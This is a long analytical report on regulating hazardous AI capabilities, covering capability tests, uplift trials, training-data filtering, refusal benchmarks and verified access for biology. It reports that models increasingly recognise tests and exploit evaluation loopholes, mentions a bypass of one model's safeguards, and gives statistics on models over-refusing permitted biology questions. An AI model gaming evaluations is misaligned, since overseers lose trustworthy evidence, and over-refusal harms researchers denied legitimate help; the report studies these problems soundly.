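The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemptions are meant to protect scientific freedom and avoid discouraging innovation.

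The university team could publish its cheaper training method without asking whether it was dangerous. Companies' interpretability and human-feedback projects would also be exempt while they remained research. Most academics would find this rule far easier to follow than one about effects on capabilities, because they usually know whether they are selling a product.

The exemption gives less protection to researchers who work with industry. Someone who develops a diagnostic model with a hospital and a start-up may be unable to show that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. A group that posts a model online so that others can check its results may need to work out whether this counts as placing the model on the market, which depends partly on whether the group is acting commercially. Defenders of open research would prefer a rule that clearly protects sharing a model for scientific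 purposes, even when a company has paid for some of the work.

People who worry about automated AI research have the opposite complaint, that the most worrying work may happen before a company releases anything. It is unclear how far the exemption applies inside a company, since prolonged internal use of a model could count as putting it into service. But the Act does not require a company to classify its experiments by whether they improve capabilities. A company can take a cheaper training method from a university's published paper and use it in experiments without any review under the Act, and the European rules for general-purpose models apply mainly once the company puts the resulting model on the market.

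## Testing what AI models can do

Testers can give a finished model problems and see what it does, so nobody has to sort the research that produced it. Most leading AI companies now base their safety policies on such tests, called capability evaluations. A company names an ability that would make serious harm much easier, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has the ability or may have it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

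*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes three common methods. The cheapest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer can usually stop testing. Another is to test for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts think an attacker would find hardest to acquire. The third is to simulate a long stretch of the threat scenario, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless substitute task with and without the model. Simulations give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

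### A threshold for biology and one for AI research

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make a known kind of weapon, and the higher one concerns experts pursuing a new kind. *BioTIER* summarises how the company applied them to recent models. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in the relevant abilities, and thought Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. The evidence suggested that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help the less skilled group, so Anthropic applied the safeguards for the lower threshold, but it concluded that the model had not reached the higher one.

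The procedure is clear, but the thresholds keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains them, reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version since February. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapon to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, defines two levels of capability in automated AI research. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if the company develops new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

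A threshold like this describes a model's effect on a whole company, so no exam can settle whether the model has crossed it. Someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted this with unusually deep access. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be plausibly interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders may therefore have no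 way to check whether a company has crossed a threshold for AI research, even when the threshold is clearly defined.

### What each kind of test shows

Knowledge tests are the simplest evidence. Some, such as the WMDP question set, cover hazardous subjects, and others cover graduate-level science in general. They are quick to run, and testers can compare scores across models. A very low score is fairly reassuring if the model answered as well as it could rather than refusing. A high score shows only that the model has a lot of biology knowledge, as any model useful to a medical student does.

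Tests of practical problem-solving come closer to measuring what an attacker would need. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories, and many of the questions include images. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities got 22.1% right on average, while the best model tested, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8%. The scores are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement in a list.

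The result seriously challenges the view that models know only what is in textbooks, since written protocols generally leave out troubleshooting. But whoever wrote each question had already noticed a problem and described it in the right terms, and a novice may be unable to do either. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

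In agent tasks, the model does the work itself, using software tools over many steps. On a set of biology tasks called ABC-Bench, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running a model's program assembled DNA with the expected sequence. These experiments are better evidence of ability than an exam score, though they cover only laboratory work that a robot can do.

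For software and AI research, the best-known agent measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In a simple form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model worked on them.

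This average covers tasks with very different results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which of these groups a particular dangerous task belongs to.

Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves someone's performance compared with using only the resources already available. Two early trials found little uplift. OpenAI gave 100 participants questions about creating biological threats, and those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those with only the internet. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

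Later models helped much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., 2026) reports that, on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, novices with AI models were more than four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper. This probably made the models look less useful than they were, because the control group did not have to find the paper.

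### The laboratory trial

The largest public trial of physical laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

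Participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Their five tasks represented skills involved in making a virus but used harmless materials. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which supplies to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

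| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost everyone failed the core sequence, and the models made no detectable difference. On the cell-growing task, the gap between people with and without the models fell just short of statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended regularly. People with the models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

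The models helped more clearly with partial progress. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. In another analysis, which they designed after seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

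The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. On one task, the AI group ordered supplies sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong details. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in tacit knowledge that is easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the other group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

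The main result is reasonable evidence against the models having a very large effect on novices, but not against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The setting was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or work for more than four hours a day, limits that a determined group would not face. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

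The models used in the trial are now well out of date. GPT-5 arrived only in the trial's final weeks, and the researchers published in February 2026, six months after the last session. No comparable laboratory trial with later models seems to have appeared. Even if a trial started now, companies would probably replace the models it tested before the results came out. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think. Its evidence includes the accuracy of newer models' guidance, but accurate guidance may still not be enough for a novice.

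### Specialised biological tools

Tests built for chatbots don't suit biological design tools, since a model that writes protein sequences can't answer exam questions. In 2025 Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed a list of "capabilities of concern" for models trained on biological data. They started from the types of experiments already singled out in dual-use policies and asked which corresponding model abilities could lead to pandemic-scale harm. Developers would test only for those abilities before release. Most design tools would pass easily, because work such as designing a better detergent enzyme doesn't involve making a virus more transmissible.

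This applies the logic of the gain-of-function rules to software, but it has a practical difficulty that those rules do not. The only sure way to learn whether a model can design a more dangerous virus is to make the virus, which would be dangerous and, with American federal funding, forbidden. Testers therefore have to rely on harmless organisms or on measurements that others have already published. A model's performance on these may not show how well it can design a more dangerous virus.

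The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It scored each on what it could do, how it might be misused, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. Thirteen were placed in the highest category of misuse-relevant capability, and eight of those were fully open source, so anyone could download, run and alter them. Chan and colleagues note that the index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was.

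The index reflects expert judgement about potential misuse, and nobody has shown that any of the 13 tools would let someone build a weapon. But the figures do show that capability thresholds are weakest for specialised tools. A few large companies with safety teams can test their chatbots before release and add safeguards later if they misjudged the risk. Many specialised tools come from research groups without safety teams, and a group cannot take back its model's weights after publishing them.

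### When a model fails a dangerous test

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, then:

chance of failing n attempts in a row = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 3% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row about 5% of the time. A hundred straight failures are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Such low rates matter most when the user can recognise a success at once, as when a program breaks into a computer, and less in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work.

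A more serious problem is that testers may not find everything a model can do. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own work can raise its performance well above what the model can do alone, and somebody may write better software after release. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

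Tests also become too easy as models improve. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running short of them. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

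METR responded in November with new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are real weaknesses, and judgement matters a great deal for automating research. But a person has to grade such work, which is slower than an automatic check, and graders can disagree.

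Companies have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Google DeepMind also sets an "alert" level below its critical threshold. *BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert level but not the critical one, and that the company took precautions anyway.

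This is sensible when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm leads to some extra engineering work and annoys some users. But it makes the threshold less informative. If a company can't rule out the ability in any of its strong models, they all get the same safeguards, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The company still has to decide which answers a model with these safeguards should refuse.

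### Banning an outcome

This kind of uncertainty is a bigger problem for laws than for voluntary policies. Suppose a statute banned any AI system capable of causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. A lawyer could object that the ban is defined by an outcome, so a court could be sure it covered a system only after that outcome had happened, when a penalty would be of little use. Before then, a developer could not tell whether it was breaking the law, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the system might do.

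The best reply is that law often forbids creating a risk, even if no harm follows. A driver who exceeds the speed limit breaks the law even if nobody is hurt, and a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe enough. A legislature can name the outcome it wants to prevent and base the legal duty on something observable that comes earlier. It could forbid releasing a model that passes a specified test for a dangerous ability, or one whose developer has not shown that it lacks that ability.

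I find no way around the cost of that reply: the earlier sign is a substitute for the danger, and substitutes can be wrong.

A speed limit works because speed is closely tied to the harm and easy to measure, but neither is yet true of what most capability tests measure. The reply is also stronger for release than for training, because a developer can examine a finished model before releasing it, while a ban on creating a capability has to take effect while the model is still changing. A developer could test the model at intervals during training and stop at a warning sign, as long as the ability did not appear suddenly between two tests. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation of its risk assessment.

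Bills before the US Congress take roughly the approach the reply suggests. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A model's legal treatment would therefore depend partly on what it can do, whereas coverage under California's law depends on training compute and revenue.

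The proposals differ in when the government would act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden of proof on them, much as drug law does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

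Limiting the growth of capabilities would require more from tests than deciding whether to block one model. Evaluators would have to measure how much more capable each model was than the last, on a scale that stayed accurate as models improved, and METR's difficulties show how hard that is. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas METR warned about results above 16 hours three months after it launched the page that reports them.

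## Can hazardous biology be separated inside an AI model?

If a capability test shows that a model contains hazardous knowledge of biology, the developer can remove that knowledge, or leave it in and have the model refuse certain questions or answer them only for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Each approach also tests whether dangerous biology can be separated from the rest of the field. If a model can lose the hazardous knowledge, or refuse to discuss it, and still be good at the rest of biology, then the separation works, at least in software.

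### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The developer starts with two collections of text, one on the hazardous subject and one covering knowledge the model should keep. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it then uses to calculate an answer. In one common form of unlearning, the developer adjusts the model until hazardous texts produce scrambled numbers while the other texts produce nearly the same numbers as before. Testers then question the model on the hazardous subject and on the others.

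The WMDP benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024, gave researchers a shared target for this work. Its biology section consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model's score is therefore only a proxy for its hazardous knowledge. The unlearning method released with the benchmark lowered scores on these questions to near chance and barely affected general knowledge, but it also made the models worse at ordinary virology.

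The benchmark also has flaws. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP questions and datasets, which gives some idea of how much expert work it takes to specify hazardous knowledge even approximately.

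### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering happens before training. The developer runs a program that scores each training document for hazardous content, discards those that score above a chosen threshold, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. To measure the effect, the developer trains a second model in the same way on unfiltered data and gives both models the same tests. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more ordinary biology.

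O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on biothreats and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage with more specialised text. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and classified nearly half of them as harmless, so the filter discarded only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

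The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP questions designed to keep a model from guessing by comparing the possible answers. On a multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, though a method applied after training lowered the scores further. Scores on general tests, including one on high-school and college biology, changed little.

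A filter that discards 8% of all documents to remove a small amount of hazardous knowledge must also discard many harmless ones. These mistakes matter less here than in a laboratory, because no researcher loses a grant and a model can usually learn the same ordinary fact from another document. That overlap between documents is probably why filtering did not remove school and college biology.

It is less clear that advanced virology did. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of ordinary biology because its questions overlapped so much with the hazardous ones. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means the experiment did not measure separation where it is hardest.

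At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of one-third, because guessing alone would score 25% and only the part above that reflects knowledge:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

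Scores did not fall significantly on ordinary chemistry and biology, code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the training data the filter removed, so outsiders can't compare its precision with that of the *Deep Ignorance* filter. The test was also fairly weak, since even the unfiltered model contained little knowledge of the hazardous material.

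Chen and colleagues tested several programs on artificial documents, and a large model following written instructions about what counted as harmful was the best at telling harmful from harmless. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. A smaller model that had learned from labelled examples worked better. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in simple instructions. People writing legal definitions of hazardous research have the same problem, and they usually don't have thousands of labelled examples to use instead.

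Both teams discarded whole documents, but an otherwise harmless document may contain a hazardous sentence, and models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. A program labelled each token as medical or not, and the model learned nothing from predicting the medical ones.

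Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry biosecurity researchers are far larger than these.

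Medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, but the most hazardous part of biology may be small and share its vocabulary with the rest of the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering whole scientific fields seems to build more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics. This is a problem for people who think the danger lies in a small core of biology, because a definition narrow enough to spare most research may be too narrow for a filter to have much effect.

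*Open Technical Problems* also does not settle whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge by combining harmless documents that pass a filter, much as Don Swanson combined papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. If models can do this routinely, even a filter that caught every hazardous document would not keep all hazardous knowledge out of the model.

### Biological models trained without viruses

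Biological design tools allow a cleaner test, because databases already label their training sequences by organism. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) out of its training data. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by the University of Virginia researcher who also tested data controls against the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that both models did worse on viral tasks.

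Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained the same kind of protein model with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

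From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained on everything improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, and those trained without viruses by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The filtered models therefore got nearly all the usual benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins, but about a third of it on viral ones.

The effect was uneven across virus families, however. Most of the loss at the largest size came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. A safeguard that works on average may therefore do little against a particular virus, so a developer would have to test each family.

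A narrow filter was surprisingly effective at reducing models' ability to predict viral sequences. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the data. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but reduced that ability only 1.6 times as much. When Maiwald and colleagues left out some viral families, the models mostly still performed well on the others. This supports proposals such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict data on selected families and leave the rest open.

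These results are better evidence for a boundary than the language-model studies, but the boundary separates viruses from other organisms, not attack from defence. A model that predicts viral protein behaviour poorly is less useful to both attackers and vaccine designers. Maiwald and colleagues also measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and they point out that there is not yet a benchmark for translating one into the other for models of this kind.

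People can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer has removed, so Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough.

### Refusing to answer

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and block certain answers. The developer can train the model to refuse, or use a separate program called a classifier to check questions and answers. Refusal allows finer distinctions than filtering, since the developer can treat two questions about the same virus differently. The developer can also change what is refused after the model's release. The two approaches work together as well. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, although some earlier researchers had expected ignorance to make refusal harder.

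*BioTIER*, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in July 2026, measures how well refusal works across the industry. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | A narrow set of topics with the highest risk | 249 | Nobody, except people testing safeguards |
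| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. For a member of the public, a model should refuse prompts in the upper two tiers and answer those in the third. When a model replied, three other models rated whether the reply contained the requested content, and all three gave the same rating about 96% of the time.

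The share of hazardous prompts each model refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, but the most cautious one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3%. Only 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts drew consistent refusals from every model, so the companies don't share a definition of hazardous biology. Even the strictest models often failed to refuse prompts on one hazardous theme, which SecureBio has not named.

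The models that refused the largest share of hazardous prompts also refused the largest share of harmless ones, but a developer can improve a lot before this trade-off starts to matter. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate of permitted answers changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google appears to have done this mostly with a filter outside the model.

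A model can also become worse at refusing prompts it should refuse without becoming more useful. Over the same weeks, correct refusals fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20. Neither answered noticeably more of the permitted prompts, since both were already answering nearly all of them.

When a developer tries to catch the last few hazardous prompts, the model answers fewer harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 96% of hazardous prompts and answered between 76% and 79% of harmless ones. The other Claude models that refused more than 90% of hazardous prompts answered between 86% and 89% of harmless ones. No model both refused 90% of the hazardous prompts and answered 90% of the harmless ones.

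Most wrongful refusals were near the boundary. The permitted tier deliberately includes 60 prompts for general or widely known information about risky subjects, such as how viruses evolve or what governments have argued about weapons treaties. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of these (38%). The other 84 permitted prompts come from fields such as protein engineering and structural biology, and it usually refused 10 of them (12%).

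SecureBio concludes that the safeguards are too strict at the margin and do not block biology in general. That is mostly right, but a biologist who was refused on one ordinary question in eight would probably look for another tool. The prompts are also not a sample of what people really ask. Hazardous questions are so rare in everyday use that, by the base-rate calculation, nearly everyone refused by such a model would be harmless.

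### Who decided where the tiers begin

All of these scores depend on the tiers being correct, but the tiers are expert judgements. SecureBio acknowledges that its risk thresholds are partly subjective and that some edge cases may remain. Reviewers had to reach consensus on each prompt before it was included, so the test probably contains few of the questions experts disagree about most. If so, the test makes the boundary look clearer than it is.

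Mirror life shows how much the classification of a topic can matter. *BioTIER* puts work on ribosomes that could lead to mirror organisms in its strictest tier, so a model should refuse to help even a verified scientist with it. Yet scientists disagree about whether to allow this work. A model that helped a chemist with such a ribosome would fail *BioTIER*'s test even though the American gain-of-function policy appears to permit the research.

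The middle tier also complicates the scores. It contains 149 of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse, and a working virologist might reasonably ask many of them. A model that cannot check who is asking can get a perfect score only if it also refuses virologists.

A correct refusal also protects less if a comparably capable model will answer the same question. *BioTIER* records only whether a model gave the substance of an answer, so a reply full of mistakes counts the same as an accurate one. A model that refused 5.6% of the prompts was permissive, but that rate doesn't show how much its answers would have helped anyone.

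### When safeguards block biologists

The effect on working scientists was clearest when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. When a classifier detected biology, it passed the question to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

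In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Most of what the first version had blocked was therefore acceptable under the company's revised rules. Patients asking about laboratory results and students asking about textbook biology should have noticed the difference. Anthropic still blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the ones it worries about.

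Professional biologists gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its example was captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily determine from the question alone whether someone wants to study such a toxin as a drug or as a poison.

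OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Neither company says how many researchers it has blocked, or what they did instead. Some will have used a weaker model with little loss, and others may have dropped an analysis that only the best model could do. Without this information, it is hard to judge whether the safeguards' benefits outweigh the harm to research.

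### Checking the person as well as the question

Verified access means giving a restricted tool or answer only to users whose identity and work someone has checked. *BioTIER* recommends this for its middle tier. A company then does not have to apply the same rule to every user, because a question too risky to answer for an anonymous user may be fine to answer for a vaccine laboratory.

In January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI proposed a similar framework for specialised biological tools in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*. It has four levels of risk. A program that predicts which proteins interact would be very low risk, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against laboratory data would be high risk. How thoroughly a developer checks a user depends on this level and on the kind of access the user wants. The requirements range from no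 check to documenting the project and working under institutional oversight.

A developer that runs a tool on its own servers can monitor its use, keep the safeguards in place and withdraw access later. It loses all of these abilities when it releases the weights. Carter and Butchello argue that server access can therefore reach more people at less risk. For example, a developer might let a small laboratory use a fairly risky tool through a website after a light check, even if it would not want to give the laboratory a copy.

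Having several tiers makes some mistakes less serious. If a company wrongly puts a harmless subject in the middle tier, a verified biologist can still get an answer. But the company has to define each tier, which creates several boundaries to argue about, and it has to judge people as well as topics.

Developers can also combine removal with verified access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of its model and store it in a separate library that the model would consult only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on confining hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for vetted users.

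Companies already run programmes of this kind. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI has multiple access routes. In April 2026 it offered specialised life-science models to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another, for government partners and vetted developers working on defences against biological threats.

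*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the conditions for OpenAI's ordinary models. Only organisations can apply. They must prove their identity, show that the person applying has authority to do so, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. They must also name someone responsible for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. Even in its special access programme, OpenAI blocks answers associated with weaponisation, much as *BioTIER* recommends for its top tier.

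These demands are reasonable for a pharmaceutical company or a large university, which will already have security staff and lawyers. They are harder for a start-up with five employees to meet, and impossible for someone working without an institution. OpenAI restricts special access further, to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Scientists in countries where few institutions are known to American companies may also struggle to prove their work is legitimate, although some of them work closest to the outbreaks the research is meant to stop.

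Rules about who may use a model, including those based on nationality, work only as well as the company's ability to identify its users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Although the dispute was about software, biologists also lost access, including Americans whom the order did not cover. The government has since lifted the restriction.

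As with orders for synthetic DNA, better checks would not reveal what users intend, and SecureBio warns that people may share their credentials. The system probably does more to stop an anonymous stranger than a malicious professional, who is the one with the skill to use a detailed answer.

Many biological tools also have no company that could vet their users. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 advanced tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed had at least one open-source component. The Virginia researcher, who sits on university promotion committees, doubts that academic developers will switch to managed access. Those committees took years to start giving credit for open software, and most would still not give comparable credit for a restricted release. A laboratory that restricted its model anyway would have to maintain a server and vet users, possibly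 for years after the model's grant ended.

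## Vague rules, secret rules and rules that go out of date

A funding ban, a DNA screening program and an AI model's refusal training all depend on a description of what is dangerous, and somebody has to decide how exact to make it and who may read it. Exact public wording tells researchers what is allowed, but it can also show attackers where to look. Vague wording reveals less but leads cautious researchers to avoid lawful work. If officials write an exact description and keep it secret, attackers learn little, but the people it applies to can't follow or contest it.

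### Descriptions that guide misuse

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A general idea can be too, because a capable team that knows a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. Drawing attention to a potent idea can create what Bostrom calls an "attention hazard", even if the idea is already public. An attacker has to find a method that works among countless ways of doing harm, and other people's warnings can shorten the search.

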